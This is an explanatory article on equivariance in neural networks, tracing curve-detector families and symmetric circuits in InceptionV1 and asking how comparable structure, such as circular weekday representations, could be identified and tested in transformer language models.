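# Does the equivariance found in vision networks carry over to transformers and language models?

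## What did researchers find in convolutional vision networks?

A function is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output in a matching, predictable way. If you rotate a photograph 90 degrees, an equivariant description of it also rotates 90 degrees. Engineers have long designed neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most current AI, to be equivariant to particular transformations, because a network that handles shifted or rotated inputs in the same way can learn from fewer examples. In 2020 a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, reported that image-recognition networks also develop equivariance that nobody designed into them. Language models use a different design, the transformer, and it is harder to determine whether equivariance arises there in the same way.

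A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products, usually replaces a negative total with zero, and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and no one chooses what each neuron responds to. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images through the 2010s, a neuron applies one small grid of weights, called a filter, at each position of the image. This produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs.

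Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by studying its activations and weights. An early example was the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill that began with *Zoom In* (2020). The project analysed networks in terms of features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, and circuits, which are sets of features and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. It concentrated on InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, to sort photographs into categories.

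### Ten curve detectors and ten rotations

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curved lines at a particular orientation. A neuron's response peaks when the curve matches that orientation and falls off smoothly as the curve turns away. By the time one neuron stops firing, another has started. The neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii and are largely unaffected by brightness, texture and colour. A simple drawn curve of the right kind can raise a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average.

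We can idealise the ten preferred orientations as lying exactly 36 degrees apart. The ten rotations by multiples of 36 degrees form a group, a set of transformations that one can compose and undo. Rotating by three steps and then by nine makes twelve steps, which is the same as two, so composition works like addition on a ten-hour clock. Mathematicians write this group Z₁₀. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) formally defines a group as a set with an associative composition, an element that changes nothing (here the rotation by zero) and an inverse for every element.

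A group acts on a set when each group element g sends each member x of the set to some member g·x. The do-nothing element must leave x unchanged, and applying h and then g must have the same effect as applying their composition gh. The same group can act on different things. For example, Z₁₀ acts on small image patches by rotating them around their centre, and on lists of ten numbers by shifting the numbers along and moving those that fall off the end back to the start.

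The curve detectors connect these two actions. Let f be the function that takes an image patch x to the list of ten activations, f(x) = (curve₁(x), …, curve₁₀(x)). A patch with a curve in the third orientation might give (0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Rotating the patch by one step moves each number one place along, giving (0, 0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). In symbols, f(g·x) = g·f(x), which is the definition of equivariance. The rotation g acts on the picture on the left side of the equation and reorders the activations on the right. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the central study of the subject, uses this example and says that the real detectors satisfy the equation at least approximately.

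A function is invariant if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged, f(g·x) = f(x). In the idealised family, the largest of the ten activations is invariant, because it depends on whether a curve is present but not on which way the curve faces. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, point out that invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group does nothing to the output, and that the general property is usually more useful in deep networks. For example, to recognise a circle, a later layer must detect curve segments that face the right way at each point of the rim, which it cannot do if an earlier layer has discarded their orientation.

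Convolutional networks are equivariant to translation by construction, but not to rotation. Because the same filter runs over every position, shifting the image shifts each activation map, apart from effects at the edges. Cohen and Welling show that rotating an image and then applying a filter gives the same result as applying the counter-rotated filter to the original image and rotating the resulting map. A single filter is therefore not equivariant to rotation. But if the network happens to learn every rotated copy of the filter, the counter-rotated filter is one of those copies. Rotating the image then rotates the maps and changes which copy produces each one, so the full set of copies is equivariant.

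Some earlier evidence suggested that training alone can produce equivariance. Cohen and Welling cite Lenc and Vedaldi, who showed in 2015 that AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, learns representations that are equivariant to flips, scaling and rotation. The 2020 study examined individual neurons and the weights between them.

### The families in InceptionV1

In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found many feature families, which are sets of neurons that are transformed versions of one another. In the first layers, the most common transformation is rotation. Edge and line detectors come in rotated copies, and so do high-low frequency detectors, which respond where a fine pattern on one side meets a coarse one on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports experiments with artificial patterns at varying angles, in which each of these neurons responded to a limited range of orientations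 and together they covered all 360 degrees. A family of line detectors covers all its orientations within 180 degrees, because a straight line looks the same after half a turn, and a family of hatched-texture detectors does so within 90.

Researchers can test whether such neurons are rotated copies of one another by rotating pictures that make one neuron fire and checking whether the others fire in turn. *Curve Detectors* did this for the curve family, which is the best-supported case.

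Other families vary in size or colour. Circle detectors exist at many scales, usually with small circles detected in early layers and large ones in late layers. Colour centre-surround detectors respond to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it, and the network has versions for different hues, as far up as the seventh or eighth layer. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, so these detectors can be arranged in a circle. Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and its opposite on the other. Shifting the hue by 180° swaps the two sides, and so does rotating the detector by 180°, so a detector with hue h + 180° and orientation θ is the same as one with hue h and orientation θ + 180°.

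The kind of symmetry changes with depth. In the middle layers, rotated copies of a detector become less prominent and horizontally flipped pairs become common. These pairs include detectors for dog snouts pointing left or right, S-shaped curves, and a human standing beside an animal. This fits the contents of photographs, in which a short edge can lie at any angle but a dog faces left about as often as right and seldom appears upside down.

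Olah and colleagues also include cases that stretch the definition of equivariance. InceptionV1 has separate detectors for dog heads with short and long snouts, and human and dog versions of the same feature. Another network, trained to recognise places, has units that vary with camera perspective. No simple operation on the pixels turns a short snout into a long one, and repeatedly lengthening a snout does not return it to its original length the way repeated rotation returns a curve to its original orientation. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that these cases would not classically count as equivariance, but think they are essentially the same thing. That judgement rests on resemblance, and group theory does not support it as it does for the curve detectors.

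### The circuits behind the families

Olah and colleagues argue that the families reflect a deeper symmetry in the weights. The weights between two neurons in a convolutional network form a small grid, with one number for each relative position, that can be viewed as an image. In the simplest circuits, features that do not change under rotation feed into features that do. High-low frequency detectors, for example, take input from one combination of earlier neurons that responds to high-frequency texture and another that responds to low-frequency texture. The weights are positive for the first combination on one side of the grid and for the second on the opposite side. The detectors all use the same inputs, but the grid of weights is rotated from one detector to the next.

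Equivariant features also combine into invariant ones, through the same rotating pattern of weights as in the previous circuit but with inputs and outputs exchanged. For example, several green-purple contrast detectors at different orientations feed a centre-surround unit that responds to green surrounded by purple, however the picture is rotated. Curve detectors similarly combine into detectors for circles and for "evolutes", curves that face away from a common centre. These circuits also repeat across scale, with the same pattern assembling small curves into a small circle and, a few layers later, large curves into a large circle. A similar circuit handles flips instead of rotations, combining left-facing and right-facing dog-head detectors into a detector for dog heads in either pose.

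When both the inputs and the outputs form families, the weight between two neurons depends on their relationship, such as the difference between their hues or orientations. Between two layers of centre-surround detectors, a neuron receives a positive weight from the neuron with its own hue, negative weights from those with slightly different hues and weights near zero from those with very different ones. Early curve detectors excite late ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation, and the spatial grid of weights rotates with the orientation. A circuit can also belong to different types for different transformations. For example, a horizontal line detector is excited by colour contrasts across the line, whatever the colours are, and inhibited by perpendicular contrasts. Rotating the line rotates this pattern, but changing the hues does not change it.

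One condition covers all these circuits. Let T be a transformation that carries each neuron to another, for instance each curve detector to its neighbour, and that moves positions in the image accordingly. The weights share the symmetry if, for every earlier neuron a and later neuron b,

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

Equivariance follows from this condition. On the original image, b computes the sum over all a of W(a → b) times the activation of a. After the image is transformed, T(a) has the activation that a had before, so T(b) computes the sum over all a of W(T(a) → T(b)) times those same activations. By the condition, this equals what b computed before, so the pattern in the later layer has also moved by T. Replacing negative totals with zero preserves equivariance because it treats all neurons alike. Adding a constant to each neuron's total also preserves it, provided the members of a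 family share the same constant.

In ordinary convolution, T is a shift of position. If ten ideal curve detectors feed ten others, the condition reduces the hundred weights between them, ignoring the spatial grids, to ten different numbers, one for each difference in orientation. These weights form a circulant matrix, in which each entry depends only on the cyclic difference between its row and column.

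InceptionV1 satisfies the condition only approximately, and the published examples do not measure how closely. For the curve circuit, Olah and colleagues picked four detectors 90 degrees apart, with clean weights and even spacing, to make the pattern easy to see. They chose the hue detectors for similar reasons. The examples establish that symmetric circuits exist in the trained network, but they cannot show what share of a layer's weights satisfies the condition, because they were selected for clarity.

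Designers can also impose the condition. Cohen and Welling did this with group convolutions, which tie weights together so that every filter automatically has rotated or reflected copies. Olah and colleagues used this kind of network to check their reading of InceptionV1. They trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1, also on ImageNet, and forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. They did not tune the model, and they called its accuracy "abysmal". Nevertheless, in the layer corresponding to the one that contains InceptionV1's ten curve detectors, they found counterparts of several large families that had formed naturally in InceptionV1: detectors for curves, object boundaries, parted fur and "divots", which are sharp curves that stick out.

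The researchers present this as a successful, non-trivial prediction. The architecture guaranteed that there would be rotated copies of some templates, but it did not determine which ones. The match with InceptionV1 in which templates were copied is therefore real evidence that the researchers had identified features that matter for the task. However, they judged the match by looking at the features, and a single untuned model is a small sample.

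### What the symmetry promised, and its limits

Equivariance can make a network easier to understand. Olah and colleagues compare interpretability to reverse engineering a computer program in which the same function appears in many places. Someone who notices the copies has to understand the function only once. Similarly, if ten neurons are one template at ten angles, with weights that rotate accordingly, then explaining one neuron also explains the other nine and how they interact. Convolutional networks already simplify translation in this way, with one neuron for each feature where a biological visual system has tens of thousands of copies at different positions. The researchers consider this a key reason why anyone can hope to understand InceptionV1 systematically. They hoped that the right equivariant architecture might reduce the complexity of early vision by another order of magnitude.

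In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of the curve family by using it to build artificial curve neurons from scratch. Across a range of radii and orientations, these neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the natural ones do. This is weaker evidence than agreement on photographs would be, but neurons built from a wrong account of the circuit would have been unlikely to match even this closely.

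The same researchers found that some families lack a transformed copy where one would be expected. The ten curve detectors leave two large angular gaps and some smaller ones, so they are not evenly spaced at 36 degrees, and Z₁₀ describes them only loosely. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, partly fill the gaps. A copy may also have slightly different wiring or a small exception to its behaviour, and anyone who understands it only through the template will miss the exception. Even a single curve detector responds less smoothly than the bump suggests, since tiny changes in a curve's angle or curvature sometimes change the activation dramatically.

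Finding the families was laborious in 2020 because researchers had to examine neurons one at a time. Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week for the curve family but spent months on it, which included hand-labelling more than 800 images for one neuron. They add that a family's basic function is usually obvious at a glance, so the months went mostly into proof and detail. That helps with shapes a person can see in a picture, but less with features nobody can picture, and researchers have since tried to automate the search.

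### Transformers and the tools for studying them

A transformer language model works on text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design in a form that suits interpretability. The model begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so that at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have contributed so far. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the update in layer l at position i is

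hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + fᵢˡ,

where h is the stream, a the contribution of attention and f that of the feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). After the last layer the model converts the stream into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current token and each earlier one, then adds some of the information from their streams to the current token's stream in proportion to those weights. The MLP processes each position separately. Its neurons are much like those of a vision network, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions.

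An important difference from InceptionV1 when looking for families is that the residual stream has, in Elhage and colleagues' words, no privileged basis. If one rotated all the stream vectors, and rotated the matrices that read from and write to the stream to match, the model would behave exactly as before. A single coordinate therefore has no special status, and there is no reason to expect ten coordinates that act as ten curve detectors. Olah and colleagues had already noted that equivariance can take forms other than transformed copies of neurons. Individual MLP neurons do have special status, but Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding MLP layers than in understanding attention.

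Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a problem the Circuits thread had already described in vision networks. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space, which works because few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network meant to separate these features. It learns to approximate an activation vector x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary and the f's are their strengths. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once.

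Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this tool to the network from the original project. Some of the directions it found matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations those neurons had missed. A double curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and one remaining double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton increased the penalty on using many directions. At least some of the missing orientations therefore came from looking at individual neurons, and the family of curve detectors was more complete than it had seemed. Gorton describes the work as a very early report that offers examples without a systematic count.

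Sparse autoencoders have weaknesses that matter for studying symmetry. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many laboratories, note that sparse autoencoders break activations into single directions without explaining how those directions are arranged geometrically. A family of features is such an arrangement. Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly. When researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million directions into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

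A direction that looks meaningful may have no effect on what the model does, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a feature as scientifically useful only once causal tests support its interpretation. The standard test is activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with a value from another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023) illustrate it with two prompts in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". A third run repeats the second but overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the first. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer.

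The result can depend on how the researcher sets up the second run. Some studies swap the key words for similar ones, as here, and others add random noise to those words' vectors. Zhang and Nanda found that in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, factual recall appeared two to five times as concentrated in certain MLP layers when they used noise as when they swapped words. They recommend swapping because noise may put the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

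## What would count as the same structure in a transformer?

Curve detectors were comparatively easy to recognise because each was a separate neuron, and researchers could rotate a picture and watch which neurons responded. In a language model, the input is text, which can't be rotated like a picture, and there is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to correspond to a single feature.

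Text does allow other transformations. Let g replace each day of the week in a passage with the following day, so that Monday becomes Tuesday and Sunday becomes Monday. Applying g seven times restores the original passage, so g generates an action of Z₇, the group of steps on a seven-hour clock. Other examples are moving a passage to a later position in the model's input and adding a fixed amount to one term of a sum. But advancing the weekdays changes only a few words, whereas rotating a photograph changes nearly every pixel. The researcher also has to know what the words mean to choose the transformation.

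### A stream without axes

As *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* argued, rotating the residual stream, along with the matrices attached to it, does not change a model's behaviour. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, explains that this holds exactly for transformers with RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its root-mean-square size before it enters a layer. Rotating a vector does not change its size, so RMSNorm divides the rotated vector by the same number.

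Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a trained model with 200 million parameters. A random rotation made its predictions very slightly worse, by much less than two training runs usually differ. Yet training had not treated all directions alike. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which would be very unlikely if features pointed in random directions. The researchers ruled out normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) supports that explanation. Rotating the coordinates of a small fitting problem changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, but changed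 plain gradient descent's solution only by rounding error.

Adam therefore leaves traces of the axes in the stream, but models do not seem to need them. Elhage and colleagues also trained a model in which every read from the stream and every write to it passed through its own random rotation, and it performed as well as the ordinary model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models of the same design, trained from different random starting points, compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream. If so, a list of the coordinates that carry a feature in one model would not help locate that feature in another.

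MLP neurons differ from the residual stream's coordinates because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which singles out the neurons' axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which studies when two networks trained on the same task must match, also treats MLP neurons as privileged axes and explains why no similar theorem holds for the stream's coordinates. Copied neurons could therefore exist in a transformer's MLP layers. In the stream, a description of a feature family must not depend on the choice of axes.

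### Copies and circles

Group theory provides such a description. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the two elements composed. (This meaning is unrelated to a network's internal representation of its input.) For n rotated copies of a detector, the natural choice is the regular representation, which has one coordinate for every group element. Its matrices move each activation one place along the list for each step of rotation. The same group also has much smaller representations. One assigns to each step the two-by-two matrix that rotates a plane by 360/n degrees, and others rotate the plane by two or three times that angle. *EquiVLA* (2026), which builds rotational symmetry into robot-control models, uses both kinds.

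An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that cannot be split into smaller ones. The regular representation can be split, and four detectors are enough to show how. Take four curve detectors 90 degrees apart, with activations a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃. Rotating the picture by a quarter turn changes the list to (a₃, a₀, a₁, a₂). Now describe the same list by four other numbers:

s = a₀ + a₁ + a₂ + a₃

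t = a₀ − a₁ + a₂ − a₃

u = a₀ − a₂

v = a₁ − a₃

The quarter turn leaves s unchanged, flips the sign of t, and rotates the point (u, v) by 90 degrees around the origin to (−v, u). The new description loses no information, since one can recover a₀ as (s + t)/4 + u/2 and the others similarly. The group now acts on s, t and the pair (u, v) separately.

This change of description is the discrete Fourier transform. For n copies, the pair at frequency k consists of the sum of aⱼ cos(2πjk/n) and the sum of aⱼ sin(2πjk/n), and one step of the group rotates it by k × 360/n degrees. Ten copies give one number that stays constant, one that changes sign at each step, and four planes. Seven copies give one constant number and three planes. Olah and colleagues compare a group representation to a frequency in the ordinary Fourier transform in a footnote to their study of InceptionV1.

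A circle appears when the detectors respond smoothly. Suppose a curve at angle θ gives detector j the activation c + cos(θ − 90°·j), where c is a constant. Then t is zero, s is 4c, and (u, v) is (2 cos θ, 2 sin θ), a point that moves around a circle as the curve rotates. One can also build the detectors from the circle by adding neurons that each read the plane along a different direction. The plane doesn't determine the number of neurons, so four or fourteen copies could read the same circle.

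A family of copies and a circle in a plane are thus the same structure in two bases when the copies' responses are broad and cosine-shaped. If each detector fires only within a narrow range of angles, its response also contains higher frequencies, and the corresponding structure is a set of circles on which the point moves at different speeds.

The weights simplify in the same way. If we ignore the spatial grids, the simplest version of InceptionV1's curve circuit for four detectors is a circulant matrix with first row (1, 0, −1, 0) and each later row shifted one place to the right. The 1 stands for excitation by the same orientation and the −1 for inhibition by the opposite one. The Fourier modes are eigenvectors of every circulant matrix, so the matrix only multiplies each one by a number, its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue at frequency k is 1 − (−1)ᵏ, which gives 0, 2, 0, 2 for k = 0, 1, 2,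 3. Frequencies 1 and 3 span the plane of u and v.

The matrix turns the four activations into (u, v, −u, −v), which sets s and t to zero and doubles u and v. A texture that excites all four detectors equally therefore has no effect on the next layer, nor does a pattern that excites two opposite detectors equally. Together, the sixteen weights preserve the plane and double the values in it. In a transformer's residual stream, one might find the same plane and doubling with no sign of four separate neurons.

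The activation function replaces negative totals with zero. This turns (u, v, −u, −v) into four non-negative numbers that add up to |u| + |v|, so a constant part returns, and usually an alternating part too. Applying the function before or after a quarter turn gives the same result, because a quarter turn only reorders the neurons, but this is not true of a 45-degree turn. We should therefore expect copies where an activation function acts on individual neurons, while circles are possible in the stream between those points.

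### Why a circular picture proves little

For almost any seven words, there is a linear map that sends a model's vector for each word to the vector for the next, and the last back to the first. Finding such a map for the weekdays, from Monday to Tuesday and so on round to Monday, is therefore not enough to show that the model's activations have a Z₇ structure specific to weekdays. If the vectors v₁ to v₇ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a linear map A with Av₁ = v₂, Av₂ = v₃, and so on up to Av₇ = v₁. In a space with thousands of dimensions, seven vectors are nearly always independent.

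A picture can be just as uninformative. Some linear projection onto a plane places the same seven vectors at the corners of a perfect heptagon. One could do this with the names of seven unrelated towns, in any of the 360 possible circular orders. A heptagon from a projection fitted to these seven points therefore reflects the geometry of high-dimensional space and is not evidence about the model.

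Principal component analysis is a stricter method because it finds the directions in which the points vary most without using the calendar. If the vectors had no relation to the calendar, seven points plotted along two of these directions would surround the centre in calendar order at most about once in 360 times. For twelve months, the figure is about one in 20 million. A plot that shows this order can therefore rule out luck, at least if the researcher did not search through many layers and planes to find it. But neighbouring days might merely resemble each other a little more than distant ones, which would produce an ordered loop without any regular rotation. The plot also cannot show whether the model uses the loop.

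Whether vectors form a circle also depends on the choice of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete unless it specifies which changes of coordinates merely redescribe it. For example, an attention head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying a query vector from one with a key vector from the other. Stretching all the keys in some direction and shrinking the queries to match leaves every score the same. This can turn a circle of keys into an ellipse without changing the model's behaviour, so lengths and angles among keys have no meaning of their own. Claims about circles are safer in the residual stream, because this stretching does not affect it and the rotations one can apply there preserve lengths and angles.

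Even after the stretching, planes remain planes, and one linear map of the plane still carries each day of the week to the next, returning to the start after seven steps. Yao and colleagues therefore treat circular days and months as two-dimensional features, which a single direction can't fully represent.

### Four tests

A convincing case for equivariance in a transformer should begin with a rotation in few dimensions. Once the points are centred, a single linear map on one plane, or on a few, should carry each member of a family, such as the days of the week, to the next. A linear map of a plane has only four entries, so two steps (Monday to Tuesday and Tuesday to Wednesday, say) determine it, and the later steps test it. In the full space that seven independent vectors span, constructing the map uses every step and leaves none to test it. The planes should also account for much of the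 difference between the members, since otherwise the rotation describes only a small part of how the model distinguishes them.

The rotation should also be stable across contexts. A model's vector for "Tuesday" depends on the words before it, and a map that works for one sentence but not for another is not a general action of the group. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined this in 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The vectors for any one day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the radius of the ring, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. Comparing all seven weekdays in the same context and subtracting their average reduced the spread to 0.23 radii. Context had mostly shifted the seven points together, preserving their arrangement and orientation. This is good evidence for a stable geometry, but the centre of the rotation moves from one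 text to the next. If a later layer read positions on the ring without accounting for context, such a shift could have the same effect as a change of day.

Symmetric geometry is of limited use if later layers don't use it, so the weights that read the planes should commute with the rotation. This means that rotating the input and then applying the weights gives the same result as applying the weights and then making the matching rotation of the output. In symbols, WR = R′W, where R and R′ are the matrices for one step of the group before and after the weights W. This is the condition on the weights of the vision circuits, stated without reference to particular neurons. If W maps one plane to another that rotates at the same speed, the condition leaves two free parameters out of four, so W can only scale the plane and turn it by a fixed angle. If W maps the plane to MLP neurons, R′ reorders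 the neurons, and they should read the plane in evenly spaced directions with equal strength. Weights that are zero on the plane also satisfy the equation and must be excluded.

We can look for symmetries between layers even though the stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues (2021) multiply the matrix one layer uses to write to the stream by the matrix a later layer uses to read from it. The product, which they call virtual weights, connects the two layers directly. Rotating the stream doesn't change this product, so a symmetry in the virtual weights cannot be an artefact of the chosen coordinates.

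Finally, interventions should have the predicted effect. Suppose a model answers "Tuesday" when asked which day follows Monday. If the model uses the circle to calculate the answer, rotating only the component in that plane by one step should change the answer to "Wednesday", and rotating it by two steps should change it to "Thursday". This form of activation patching is a stricter test than pasting in the complete vector from a prompt about Tuesday, which would also carry over every other difference between the two words. An equally large change in a randomly chosen plane should not have the same effect.

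The rotation and its stability concern geometry, the commuting condition concerns weights, and interventions concern computation. A model can have one of these kinds of symmetry without another. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports such a case in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The model places months on a circle, and a researcher who looked only at that geometry would have guessed the wrong method for how it adds them. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for plain numbers, and only then converts 14 to February.

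### What theory predicts

Some mathematical results describe when symmetry must appear inside a network. They assume that the network's behaviour already has the symmetry and derive what this implies for its weights.

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that for certain networks invariance forces Fourier structure. In the simplest case, a single neuron has d weights, one for each element of Z_d, and its output stays the same when the input is shifted by one place. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so the shifted weights compute the same function as the original ones. The proof also assumes what the researchers call unitary symmetries: if two sets of weights have equal size and compute the same function, each neuron's weights in one set are those in the other times a complex number of absolute value one. Shifting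 the weights therefore multiplies them all by some constant c. After d shifts they return to their original values, so c to the power d is 1. The weights must then be w, wc, wc² and so on, which is a Fourier mode.

The theorem covers every finite group. When the order of composition matters, as it does for the rotations and reflections of a triangle, the constant c becomes a matrix and the weights follow an irreducible representation of the group. If the weights also satisfy an orthogonality condition, the layer is the group's Fourier transform, up to a simple change within each component. Approximate invariance, within certain bounds, is enough to recover the group. The researchers trained small networks of a suitable type on data with a hidden symmetry, for three groups of six or eight elements, and recovered the correct multiplication table from the weights each time. With noisy data,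 this still worked in most runs up to a noise level of about half a standard deviation.

Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is far from ordinary practice. It uses complex weights, whereas standard networks use real ones, and in a deep network it constrains only the first layer. They do not know whether attention fits their assumptions. The theory also does not cover patterns confined to a small patch of an image, which is the kind early vision layers contain. Language poses a further difficulty because the theorem concerns invariance. A model that answers questions about the calendar needs equivariance, since its output must change with the weekday.

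*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) shows that an equivariant network need not have equivariant layers. Its counterexample has two inputs and one hidden neuron. The neuron depends only on the first input, and the output layer multiplies the neuron's value by zero. The output is always zero, so the network is invariant to swapping the inputs. But the first layer treats the two inputs differently, and no choice of group action on the hidden neuron can make it equivariant. Setting the first layer's nonzero weight to zero would make the layer equivariant without changing the network's output.

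In another of their cases, which is harder to dismiss, every image in a collection contains some important feature in several orientations at once. A network can then detect the feature in one orientation and ignore the rest. It will give the same answer when an image from the collection is rotated, although its layers are not equivariant. For a small network, this can even be a better use of its neurons. Symmetric training data may therefore lead to an asymmetric solution that works just as well on those data.

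The same paper explains why vision networks form copies in particular. ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, commutes only with matrices that reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors. So if every layer of a ReLU network is equivariant, the group must act on the neurons by permuting and rescaling them. Bökman and Kahl prove that an equivariant network must have equivariant layers, but only in the narrow case of two-layer networks with invertible square weight matrices. For larger convolutional networks, they conjecture that training on images that are equally likely in mirrored form usually leads to a network close to one with mirror symmetry built in.

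They tested the conjecture by mirroring all the filters of a trained network, reordering the mirrored neurons to match the originals as closely as possible, and averaging the two sets of weights. If the symmetry were perfect, averaging would not reduce accuracy. VGG11, a convolutional network they trained on small photographs, lost 4.0 per cent of its accuracy when the training images included mirrored copies, and 0.2 per cent when training also penalised different outputs for an image and its mirror image. ResNet-50, a larger network, lost between 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points under two standard training recipes, compared with about 20 points when two separately trained networks were merged. Networks trained without labels lost more, 8 to 17 per cent of their accuracy, even though their training encouraged them to ignore mirroring. The conjecture therefore holds fairly well for standard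 training, but the evidence comes from a single symmetry in convolutional networks.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general result. Its main assumption is that the parameters are identifiable, meaning that any two sets of weights computing the same function differ only by harmless internal changes, such as reordering the hidden neurons. Given an equivariant network, one can change the weights of the first layer so that it treats every input x as g·x, and those of the last layer so that it undoes g on the output. By equivariance the two changes cancel, so the network still computes the same function. By identifiability, the new weights must then be the old ones with the hidden neurons reordered. This reordering is the action of g on the hidden layers, and every layer is equivariant with respect to it.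 The theorem allows for idle and duplicate neurons, and it handles Bökman and Kahl's counterexample by first setting useless weights to zero.

How much this means for a transformer depends on whether transformers are identifiable, and nobody has proved that they are. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for networks whose activation function is tanh, one of a family of similar smooth functions, or a large power. For deep ReLU networks, it is a well-known open problem. One obstacle is that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so two neurons with opposite weights can together pass a signal through unchanged. The same identity holds for GELU, a smoother function common in transformers. For attention, the only proof covers a simplified version with one head and no softmax, the step that converts scores into attention weights. That proof also leaves out skip connections, the additions that create the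 residual stream.

Shahverdi and colleagues illustrate the theory with small networks they trained on photographs, adding a penalty for violating mirror symmetry. With tanh, the first-layer filters were either symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with reversed sign. With GELU, the pattern was less clean, and many filters had a negated copy, as expected if the network was bypassing the activation function. In a network with eight attention heads, mirroring the image mirrored the attention pattern of most heads, and two heads swapped roles. In theory, a group can also act on a head's output by any invertible matrix, so it could rotate a plane within a single head without any copied heads.

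Experiments have gone beyond what these theorems cover. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with skip connections and normalisation to recognise objects from lists of 3D points. The models learned from a limited number of rotated examples to give nearly the same answer whichever way an object faced, including for a range of rotations absent from training. They had much more trouble with transformations that distort angles.

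The mechanism was visible in the attention scores. The score between points xᵢ and xⱼ has the form xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix, and rotating the object by R replaces B with RBRᵀ. If B commutes with the rotation, the scores do not change. For the attention pattern to stay the same, only the differences between each point's scores have to stay the same, because adding a constant to all of them does not change the softmax output. In the trained models, the attention patterns for new objects barely changed under rotation. This is direct evidence that an ordinary transformer can learn a symmetry that nobody built into it. But the models had only two layers, and the experimenters supplied the symmetry through rotated copies of objects whose labels do not depend on direction.

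Ordinary text rarely has such an exact symmetry. Moving the weekdays in a sentence about Black Friday forward by one changes the likely continuation, because shops hold no comparable sale on Saturday. A model that predicts text well therefore has to treat the days differently. The question "Which day comes three days after Monday?" does have the symmetry, because moving the given day forward by one moves the answer forward by one. But the proof by Shahverdi and colleagues requires two sets of weights to compute the same function on every input, and agreement on calendar questions alone constrains the weights much less. Circles could also arise from patterns in the data. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) proves that symmetric patterns of word co-occurrence produce word vectors built from irreps, which would give a model symmetric geometry even if no later layer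 used it.

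## Do transformers learn the symmetry of position?

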